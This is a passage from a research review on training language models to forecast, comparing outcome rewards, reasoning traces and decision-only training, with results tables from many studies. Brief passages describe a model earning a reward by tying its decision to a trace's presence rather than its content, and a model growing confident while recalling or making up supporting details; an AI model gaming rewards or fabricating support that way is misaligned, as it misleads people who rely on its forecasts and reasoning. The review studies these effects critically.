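The researchers saved the model at several stages of training, and its summaries of its reasoning show what the reward had changed. One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence, citing an article about tariffs on Samsung. Midway through, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence. Later it answered China with 30% confidence. It never gave the right answer, but its score rose from −0.72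 to −0.09 because training had lowered its confidence.

In another case the answer itself improved. The question was who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitor programme, and the background mentioned the US Secretary of State. The untrained model answered Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, with 95% confidence, because the articles were about her. The later version used the mention of the Secretary of State and correctly answered Marco Rubio, with 70% confidence. But its summary also wrongly placed Rubio in the post in 2024. Rewarding the correct outcome reinforces that mistake along with the correct use of the background.

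These are single examples, but wider measurements also suggest that the gains were uneven. On the *Guardian* questions, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% for world news, based on only 20 questions, and did not change for sport. The average violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026 on a measure of how far a bettor could exploit inconsistencies between forecasts about related events. But violations of one basic rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, rose from 0.043 to 0.063. A model that had learned a sound general method for handling probabilities should have improved on this rule too.

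### Yes-or-no questions

A model that guesses on a balanced yes-or-no question is right half the time, and outcome training may then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 65% of the time and careless reasoning 50%, a right answer is only 1.3 times as likely after sound reasoning. On a question with dozens of possible answers, the figures might be 30% and 3%, making a right answer ten times as likely. This is why OpenForecaster's developers preferred open-ended questions.

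One experiment compared training on open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions and an even mixture of the two, using 20,000 questions in each case. The model was then scored on open-ended questions, where higher is better. Its score rose from −0.009 before training to 0.086 with open-ended questions alone, 0.065 with the mixture and only 0.004 with yes-or-no questions alone. But the yes-or-no questions came from a betting site and went back five years, so the model had probably read about many of the events, and recall may explain some of the low score.

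The result is also evidence that skills don't transfer easily between tasks. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. If question format limits what carries over, a developer can't assume that training on news stories will help with insurance claims.

A model can still learn from yes-or-no questions when there are enough of them. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a second experiment, added 100,000 questions generated by software. The main reward was the negative Brier score. They tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Lower scores are better in both columns.

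| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of the group average. The ReMax and GRPO versions both clearly beat the starting model and closed about two fifths of its gap to the market. The comparison with o1, a much larger reasoning model, is less certain, because the ReMax result benefits from combining seven forecasts and the GRPO version's lead was not statistically significant.

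Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying or selling one share in every test question at the market price, plus one cent for costs. Trading on the ReMax forecasts made $52 on an outlay of $433, compared with $39 for o1's forecasts. If the questions were independent, luck would typically move such a total by about $14, so the profit is unlikely to be luck alone. The $13 lead over o1 could more easily be luck. Nearly all the ReMax profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Where the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

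Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, as do all four who wrote *Future-as-Label*. The company has a commercial interest in these results because its proprietary system generated the 100,000 extra questions.

### Drift towards certainty

Outcome training can push a model towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. Lee and colleagues warn that this is likely after enough passes through the same questions, because the model can memorize each result instead of learning how to search and reason. Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they repeated questions, so they used each one only once, in date order.

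The choice of algorithm also affected how often forecasts were extreme. With the original GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. One trace contained an argument that Donald Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" twenty times at a press event, and ended with a probability of exactly zero. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, which distorts rewards on questions with two outcomes, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. The change also caused some traces to switch between English and Chinese or turn into nonsense.

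In the larger experiment, the researchers dealt with this by deducting reward for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations. The scorer could also add reward for the quality of the explanation. With these measures, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. These measures also meant that the reward no longer depended on outcomes alone, so the best results in the table can't show what a pure outcome reward would have achieved at that scale.

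Some events are almost certain, so extreme forecasts can be appropriate. Calibration is a better test than how extreme the forecasts are, and it improved in the trained models. Training also doesn't always need to be limited to one pass through the questions. OpenForecaster went through its questions five times, and its calibration improved on the held-out test.

### Better calibration or better judgement

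*Future-as-Label* is a cleaner test of outcome rewards. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated yes-or-no questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. The model wrote four traces per question, and the only reward was the logarithmic score. They tested it on 500 generated questions and 293 human-written Metaculus questions, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. The table gives the Brier score (BS) and expected calibration error (ECE).

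| Model | Metaculus BS | Metaculus ECE | Generated BS | Generated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| After outcome training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The improvement is large, and taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model came nowhere near matching it. It also carried over from generated questions to questions written by people. But the untrained model's forecasts were poor, barely better than always answering 50%. The comparison doesn't include market prices, so it doesn't show how the trained model would compare with informed people.

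Much of the gain could have come from calibration. The Brier score includes a penalty for miscalibration of at least the square of the expected calibration error. For the untrained model on Metaculus, that square is 0.047 (0.218²). Someone who knew the pattern of the model's errors could have adjusted its stated probabilities and lowered the score from 0.247 to about 0.20 without changing its reasoning. Outcome training lowered the score to 0.179, so the model probably also became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But adjusting the probabilities might have achieved over two thirds of the improvement.

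An overconfident model can improve its score on almost any subject by hedging, and hedging carries over well to new subjects. OpenForecaster became better calibrated even on general knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting. Better calibration is useful to anyone who relies on the probabilities, but it is weaker evidence that training on outcomes teaches a model how to reason about a particular market or election.

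### Learning to search

In the experiments above, the developers supplied the news, so the model had no chance to learn what to look for. *FutureWorld* makes searching part of the training. Every evening its software collects questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The next evening the software looks up the results, scores each forecast with the negative Brier score and updates the model. Because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecasts, the results can't leak into training.

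The researchers ran this cycle for eight days with three small models, then tested each day's versions on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day, although the paper shows these results only as curves. The models also did better on a separate benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions, which suggests some transfer between formats.

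The delay was short because the researchers chose questions that would resolve within a day. Even so, they discarded an average of 36% of the questions because the software couldn't retrieve a result in time. A developer interested in elections or long-term investments would have to wait much longer. The models could also consult prediction markets during their searches, so a model could improve its score by learning to look up the market price. That is a sensible way to forecast, but it means a better score doesn't necessarily show that the model's own judgement improved.

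### Models that had already learned from traces

Advocates of trace training have a strong reply to all of these results, because outcome training rarely started from scratch. The 14-billion-parameter model that Turtel and colleagues used had already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen3 models in OpenForecaster and *Future-as-Label* also wrote reasoning before their forecasting training. Outcomes may have taught these models when to trust reasoning skills they first learned from traces.

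The best counterexample is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. The model had no earlier reinforcement learning, yet outcome training raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points on the 302 test questions, putting it ahead of Qwen3-235B. Its results kept improving as the researchers added questions. In mathematics, Rahman and colleagues found that a smaller Llama model of the same kind gained nothing from weak rewards. The forecasting rewards were also noisy, but there were 52,000 questions instead of a handful. Traces may still have helped, since instruction-tuned models have usually seen some worked solutions.

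The same researchers also tested adding traces. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 10,000 traces from Grok-3-Mini and then applied the usual outcome training. The resulting model had higher accuracy and much better calibration, but a slightly worse Brier score. Fine-tuning on the traces took about 40 hours on a single high-end processor, while the main outcome training run took about 1,000. Because the traces add so little computation, they are worth trying as a first stage even for someone who believes the final stage should train on outcomes.

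Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested trace training without an outcome reward. Their environment replays past Polymarket questions at several dates and lets a model search only the news available by each date. They recorded how Qwen3-235B researched and answered questions, then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reproduce the full records. On 230 later events, the smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%.

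These scores use a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for every option and runs from 0 to 2, so they can't be compared with the ones above. Spreading the probability evenly over the options scored 0.771, and the market scored 0.498. The fine-tuned model was only slightly better than an even spread. On yes-or-no questions it scored 0.539, worse than the 0.5 from always saying 50%. It made 3.7 tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4, so its improvement may have come mainly from learning to search more.

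The comparison included no outcome-trained model. *Forecast-Dojo* shows that traces can improve a weak forecaster, and the other experiments show that outcomes can too. Of those experiments, only the 10,000-trace test combines the two, and its results are mixed.

### How far models are from the market

Market prices, which combine the judgement of many people with money at stake, are a demanding benchmark for forecasting models. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four web search services returned for 150 open questions from mid-September 2026. After the events, they gave one service's stored results to several general-purpose models that they had not trained for forecasting, and hid the market prices. On the 144 questions that had resolved, the last forecasts before each event scored as follows.

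| Forecaster | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 59.7% |
| Market price | 0.176 | 71.9% |

Every model scored worse than the market, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had resolved. Most of these are their developers' faster, cheaper models, so stronger ones might do better. But all twelve models in *Forecast-Dojo*'s main evaluation, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, also scored worse than the market.

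The trading results were also less encouraging than the earlier simulation's. Tao and colleagues bet on each model's forecasts where they disagreed with the market. Every model lost money when they closed the positions at the next collection date, and holding the positions to the end reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. They charged exchange fees plus half the gap between buying and selling prices, which is a more realistic cost than a flat cent per share.

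The average forecast of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market, so calibration does not explain the gap. The average forecast was only about half as good as the market at giving different probabilities to events that turned out differently. Tao and colleagues used a model to identify what went wrong in the forecasts that trailed the market most. By its assessment, public information missing from the evidence accounted for nearly three times as much of the shortfall as misreading the evidence. Changing one model's search service changed its Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four models.

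Outcome training has succeeded most clearly in calibration, where these newer models no longer lag behind the market. To close the remaining gap, it would have to teach models to find the evidence that distinguishes one case from another. Rewarding outcomes can teach this only if the model chooses its own searches during training, as in *FutureWorld*. Even then, a model that never finds the decisive document gets no reward that would teach it to look for it.

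## The case for training the decision without reasoning

Advocates of decision-only training argue that people often can't fully explain how they make uncertain choices. An experienced lender may weigh income, spending, job history and a dozen other cues at once, and judge applicants well without knowing how much each cue counted. If asked to explain a decision, the lender will probably name the two or three cues that are easiest to put into words. A model trained on that explanation learns a simpler rule than the one the lender used, but it could in principle learn the full weighing from the decisions alone, because its internal calculations don't have to be expressed in sentences.

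Another argument for training without reasoning is that a written trace counts for far more in the training loss than the answer does, because it has many more tokens. If the target is only "78%", every update to the model trains the forecast. Advocates would therefore leave out the text and put their effort into finding the best number for the target.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists reported in 1990 that people recognise a face less well after describing it in words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for similar effects in language models. They tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning on six tasks that verbal thinking makes people worse at.

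In one task, models received 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a subset of the problems, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o without reasoning scored 94.0%. Reasoning reduced accuracy less in most other models, and it slightly improved accuracy in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

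In another task, models had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature predicted the group correctly for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. Without reasoning, GPT-4o learned all ten labels in about three passes through the list. With reasoning, it still got only eight right after 15 passes, probably because it kept applying the rule based on that one feature. Advocates of decision-only training worry about this kind of failure, in which reasoning favours a rule that is easy to state. But reasoning did no harm when the prompt included an instruction to match licence plates. The harm came from a bad strategy, which better traces might also have corrected.

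The task closest to the lender's decision, choosing the best of four apartments each described by 80 statements, produced the opposite result. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50% to 62% on the closest choices and from 81% to 95% on the clearest. GPT-4o gained seven points on the clearest choices and lost a point or two on the others. People do badly at this task because they can't hold so many facts in mind, whereas a model can reread the statements and add them up. Written reasoning can therefore handle many cues if they are already in words. It hurt performance most where the pattern was hard to state.

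These models date from 2024, and later results are mixed. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and found little evidence that reasoning lowered their accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on letters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning hurt Qwen3.6-27B on some of these tasks and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, while DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored above 99% on two of them. In *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant and hurt on some trick questions about everyday physics. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that researchers have collected examples of reasoning helping and hurting without a principled account of which tasks it helps and which it hurts. For now, developers have to test the effect on their own task.

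### Longer reasoning and calibration

Forecasters and traders also need to know how confident to be, and findings conflict on whether reasoning helps with this. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reported that reasoning models were better calibrated than other models and that their calibration improved as the reasoning trace went on. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow reasoning. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that on questions with several correct answers, longer traces led to lower confidence and better calibration.

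Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as they let it reason for longer. They used statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists label their own confidence from low to very high, and asked models to guess the hidden label. The guesses were scored against the experts' confidence, not later events, so the result concerns agreement with experts more than calibration in the usual sense. Web search raised the best model's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that information matters more than reasoning. But the public reports print the labels next to the statements, so the search may have found the answers.

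*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. These figures are weak evidence about calibration overall, because any rise in confidence makes calibration worse when every answer is wrong. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows how confidence can rise during reasoning. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b first expressed uncertainty about a factual question, then gradually became confident without finding the information. Elsewhere it recalled or made up details that supported its first guess.

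Some of the conflict may arise because the studies that favour reasoning mostly compare some reasoning with none, whereas the critical ones extend traces that are already long. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. The effect of reasoning probably also depends on whether the model has the information it needs. Reasoning may reveal reasons for doubt when the model can work out the answer, but when a decisive fact is missing, it can only elaborate on what the model has. Forecasting models often lack such facts. Tao and colleagues attributed far more of their models' shortfall against the market to missing evidence than to misread evidence.

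*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to reason makes them express more uncertainty, but that the uncertainty they express often doesn't predict whether the answer is right. None of these studies scored forecasts of future events. They weaken the assumption that more reasoning gives more reliable probabilities, but they don't show that a forecaster would do better without reasoning.

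### Learning from an optimal reasoner's choices

The best evidence for decision-only training comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), in which models acted as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It recommended one and was then told which flight the simulated user had chosen. The user's preferences stayed fixed across rounds. For each feature, the user could have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 kinds of user, excluding the one with no preferences at all. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

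Because there are only 624 kinds of user, a simple program can reason optimally. It starts by treating them all as equally likely, discards those whose preferences don't fit the choices so far, and recommends the flight that scores best on the average of the remaining preferences. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Three small language models scored 37% or 38% after five rounds, hardly better than guessing. Prompting one of them, Gemma 2 9B, to think step by step brought it to 39%. Even when the prompt included the program's conclusions about the user in words, Gemma was right only 38% of the time.

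Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 6,240 conversations, with only the recommendations as targets. In one version, the target was always the flight the user chose. In the other, it was the program's best guess, which was wrong about 40% of the time, mostly in the early rounds. The table shows percentage accuracy after five rounds. The models had no training on the web shopping task, in which they recommended real products to simulated shoppers.

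| Task and model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights, Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping, Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Web shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

All three models learned more from a teacher that was often wrong than from one that was always right.

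### Why a best guess can teach more than the truth

A smaller version of the task shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of user, who want the cheapest flight, the earliest, the one with the fewest stops or the shortest. In the first round, the user picks a flight that is the cheapest and the earliest and has the fewest stops, although another flight is shorter. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each kind of user by the chance that such a user would make this choice, then divides by the overall chance of the choice. For the user who wants the cheapest flight, this gives

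P(cheapest | choice) = (1/4 × 1) / (3/4) = 1/3.

The same calculation gives 1/3 for the users who want the earliest flight or the fewest stops, and zero for the user who wants the shortest flight.

In the second round, flight A is the cheapest and has the fewest stops, flight B is the earliest and flight C is the shortest. The user will choose A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so the best recommendation is A. The optimal program supplies A as the target in every conversation that has begun this way, so one example is enough to teach the model the best recommendation. If the target is instead the user's true choice, it will be A in two thirds of these conversations and B in the rest, and the model cannot predict which from the conversation so far. With one such example, the model learns the worse recommendation one time in three. With nine examples, B is still the more common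 target 14% of the time.

The true choice is like the result of the SpaceX launch, and the best guess is like the 78% forecast. With unlimited data, the model could learn the same probabilities from the true choices, so the main advantage of the best guess is that it removes luck from the training target. This should matter most in fields with few recorded outcomes. But noise in the true choices may not fully explain the advantage, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more training conversations.

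The researchers also tested whether some wrong targets might help by preventing the model from memorising. When they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong flights, Gemma reached only 45%, so the mistakes have to be ones that the evidence supported at the time. The teacher's assumptions don't have to be exactly right, though. When the researchers gave the program two mistaken starting beliefs about which users were common, Gemma still reached 71% and 66%, compared with 61% when trained on the true choices.

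### Beliefs without written reasoning

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models from the flight experiment to test whether they had learned a real method for handling evidence or only habits of choice, as an advocate of trace training might object. The Gemma model trained on best guesses made the same recommendation as the optimal program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on true choices. Its mistakes were also more reasonable. When it was wrong, it gave the option the program ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the other model.

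The researchers then trained probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a language model's internal activity. The probes could recover the optimal program's estimate of the user's preferences from the activity of both trained models, but more accurately from the model trained on best guesses. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers overwrote part of the internal activity with a pattern typical of a particular kind of user, such as one who likes cheap flights. The recommendation should then change in some cases and stay the same in others. Averaged over both kinds of case, the model trained on best guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, and the model trained on true choices 52%, which is close to chance.

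In another test, recommendations were calculated outside each model from the beliefs that the probes recovered. Agreement with the optimal program rose by only 2 points, to 86%, for the model trained on best guesses, but by 9 points, to 78%, for the model trained on true choices. The model trained on true choices had therefore learned more about the user than it used in its own recommendations.

These results resolve much of the objection. Decision-only training produced something like the belief about the user that a good written trace would have included. But the tests worked because the researchers knew which beliefs to look for, and someone relying on the recommendation can't inspect the model's beliefs in the same way.

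Qiu and colleagues ran one small test of adding text. They trained Gemma on the program's written estimates of the user's preferences, such as a rating for price from 1 to 5. Gemma's recommendations were 55% accurate after training on the estimates alone, 76% after training on the choices alone, and 78% after training on both. Short ratings are not full reasoning traces, so the test doesn't settle whether traces would have added more. The three models also predate the general use of reasoning training, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for models that have had it.

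### Where the best guesses would come from

An optimal reasoner of this kind exists only where the odds are known. The flight program, for example, needs a complete list of possible users and a rule for how each of them chooses. Nobody can list the possible situations behind an election or a share price, or say how likely each one was to produce today's news.

The web shopping results are a partial answer, because shoppers' possible wishes are too varied for a program to model exactly. Training on flight booking still helped with shopping, and among the flight-trained models, those trained on best guesses still did best. But models that Qiu and colleagues trained directly on shopping conversations reached 81% to 84%, well above the 69% to 73% for models trained on flights. Shopping is also structured like flight booking, since in both tasks the hidden preference stays fixed and feedback follows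 every choice. A market is much less similar, because its hidden causes change and the feedback is noisy.

A model can also outperform its teacher when the teacher's assumptions are wrong. The program that taught these models permanently rules out a kind of user after one choice that doesn't fit. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to act as users, whose choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. The models trained on the program's best guesses had learned its general approach without this rigidity, and they did better than the program on these users.

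In forecasting, the nearest substitute for an optimal reasoner is a market price, which Lee and colleagues recommend as a training target when there are few similar events. Like the program's best guess, a price reflects the evidence available that day and not later chance events. The experiment with mistaken starting beliefs suggests that training on a somewhat biased teacher's guesses can still work better than training on the correct answers. But it tested only two sets of mistakes in a simple simulation, and a market could be wrong in worse ways. For decisions without a market price, the developer would need experts or a stronger model to supply the targets, and would have to trust their judgement.

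### Deciding when to speak

*Why2Speak*, by Mendi and Bent, compares decisions with and without reasoning in the same model. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or reason first. The dataset contains about 16,000 synthetic conversations between several people. At each of 173,000 points in these conversations, an assistant must either speak, for example to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. It should speak at about 13% of them.

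The main measure was macro-F1. The F1 score for each option combines how often the model was right when it chose that option with the share of cases calling for that option that it identified. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so both options count equally even though few moments called for speech. The test used 400 moments, and the published error rates imply that 38 of them called for speech. The counts below are calculated from these figures.

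| Model | Macro-F1 | Missed moments (of 38) | Needless interruptions (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reasoning | 0.096 | 1 | 358 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.536 | 22 | 84 |
| Decision-only training, no reasoning | 0.620 | 3 | 100 |
| Decision-only training, with reasoning | 0.367 | 9 | 226 |
| Always silent | 0.475 | 38 | 0 |

Before training, the model interrupted almost every time unless it reasoned first. After decision-only training, it did best without reasoning, missing far fewer moments to speak but interrupting slightly more often. The training also damaged its ability to reason. When the trained model had to reason first, it scored worse than an assistant that never speaks. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, showed the same pattern after decision-only training, scoring 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it.

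The model that scored 0.620 had learned from labelled decisions and the reasoning model that scored 0.536 had not, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning alone. The researchers also trained the reasoning model on its own successful traces, applying the loss only to the decisions at the end, but it scored worse than before. They attributed the decline to training sets with too many moments that called for speech, but the model scored only 0.455 even when the proportion was the usual 13%. Training on its own successes also gave the model no examples of how to handle the moments it got wrong.

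Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which sampled eight traces for each moment and rewarded correct decisions, did no better. If the model should speak but each trace has a 99% chance of ending in silence, all eight will end in silence 92% of the time (0.99⁸). They then receive the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. In training, all eight traces received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups. A reward that also depended on stated confidence might have differed between some of these traces.

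But the missing signal can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers doubled the group size, made the sampling more random and trained for longer, only about 3 in 16 groups had no difference in reward, yet performance levelled off at the same score. Changing the reward to penalise missed moments reduced the misses to 6 of 38, but the model then interrupted at 286 of the other 362 moments.

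The experiment didn't include traces from a stronger teacher, which advocates of trace training would recommend. Training on them could have helped the model recognise the moments it was missing. The labels were also plentiful and came with the synthetic conversations, so the experiment doesn't test learning from a few results that depend on luck. It does show that developers can't assume a good decision model will still make good decisions after they add reasoning.

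### What the audits of the reasoning found

The researchers also examined whether the reasoning contributed to the decision. They trained probes to predict the decision from each model's internal activity, and scored them from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. In the model trained on decisions alone, a probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything. In the reasoning model, a probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, barely more than the 0.631 achieved from the words of the conversation alone. The score was still no higher than 0.68 three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 at the end. This suggests that the reasoning model reached its decision late, rather than writing a justification for a choice it had already made. However, the final score may partly reflect a conclusion the model had just written, and the early signal was somewhat clearer on full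 conversations.

The reasons stated in the traces are harder to judge. Reinforcement learning raised the share of traces that named the right kind of problem in the conversation, such as a factual error, from 38% to as much as 47%. But two people who classified the same 120 traces agreed on only 38% of them, so the categories are too vague to support a strong conclusion.

To test how the text influenced decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Disturbing the usual format was enough to push the model back towards interrupting, so the 27.7% alone is not strong evidence that decisions depended on the reasoning. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is better evidence that the content matters, since the first half of the real reasoning kept more decisions in place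 than filler did.

The researchers also tried to strengthen this link by adding a reward whenever completing the reasoning led to a different decision from cutting it short. Across three training runs with this reward, the gap between real reasoning and filler was 6 to 11 points, no larger than in the untrained model. With a reward for accuracy alone, the gap ranged from −7 to +11 points. The added reward probably failed because it didn't compare real reasoning with filler, so a model could earn it by making its decision depend on whether a trace was present, regardless of what the trace said.

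## Does the content of a trace matter, or only its form?

A model that forecasts better after trace training may have learned from what the traces say, such as how often rocket tests succeed. It may have learned only their form, such as considering both success and failure before giving a number. Or the words may hardly matter, and the model may benefit from having more tokens in which to compute. The explanation affects what a developer should pay for, because expert knowledge costs far more than a template, and filler text such as a row of dots costs almost nothing.

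Extra tokens can help because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model that writes sixty tokens before answering "78%" gets sixty more rounds of calculation than one that answers immediately, and each round can use the results of earlier ones. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as a way to carry the state of a calculation from one round to the next. On this view, a token can help the model reach an answer even if it doesn't mean what a reader takes it to mean.

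### Four controls

Researchers distinguish between these explanations by damaging the traces in different ways before training. The table shows each control applied to the SpaceX example, with the target forecast kept at 78%.

| Control | Altered trace | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts, same layout | "A test in February has a 35% chance of success…" | Accurate content |
| Shuffled steps | The original sentences in random order | Logical order |
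| Trace from another case | A sound trace about an election | Any connection with the question |
| Filler of equal length | A row of dots | All meaning and layout |

If filler dots help as much as the original trace, the gain comes from extra computation. If a trace about an election helps but dots don't, the layout or style must contribute something. If only the original trace helps, its content matters.

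Researchers had already tested filler by 2024, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the experiments. Goyal and colleagues added a special "pause" token, which improved results when the model had been both pretrained and fine-tuned with it. Pfau and colleagues used repeated filler tokens on a puzzle about finding three numbers with a given sum. Filler worked almost as well as a written trace on this puzzle because the model could check many combinations in parallel. It did not replace traces in which each step depends on the one before, because filler tokens are the same whatever the model has just calculated, so the model can't use them to write down an intermediate result and build on it.

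### Changing the content and the structure of long traces

Li, Cao and colleagues altered content and structure separately in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of 4,618 long traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview had solved mathematics problems correctly. For the wrong-answer version, they used a similar number of traces that had ended in wrong answers. When they changed the structure, they left the worked solution after the trace intact. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

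| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

The researchers conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The claim about content is too strong. Unaltered traces added 9.6 points, and randomising 70% of the digits removed 4.3 of them, nearly half the benefit. Some of the tests are also small, so differences of a point or two mean little.

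Simple arithmetic probably explains the collapse between 70% and 100%. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%). The errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, so each appears only 7% of the time. The correct digit is still the best prediction, and the model can learn it. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model has nothing to learn.

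"Structure" here means the logical connection between steps, not a template. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on steps from other traces, it would write a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". It had learned to imitate the style of careful reasoning, but its accuracy was no better than before training. Adding fixed headings to traces will probably help little if the steps under them don't follow from one another.

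### Wrong facts with right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran the wrong-facts control on questions about short texts. Each trace had two steps, one naming the type of question and one quoting the relevant fact. In the corrupted version, both steps were wrong but were still followed by the correct answer. One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while also employed at Haigazian University in the 1960s. A small Llama model trained on the corrupted traces cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia.

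Across three sets of questions, the incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy. But the model could learn much of the task without any trace. On the questions about dates, fine-tuning on answers alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 6% to 60%.

In the same study, models trained on long, rambling traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most accurate, ahead of those trained on the tidy two-step traces, but the 100 participants rated the DeepSeek-R1 traces the hardest to follow. A template that suits a human reviewer may therefore be a poor choice for training.

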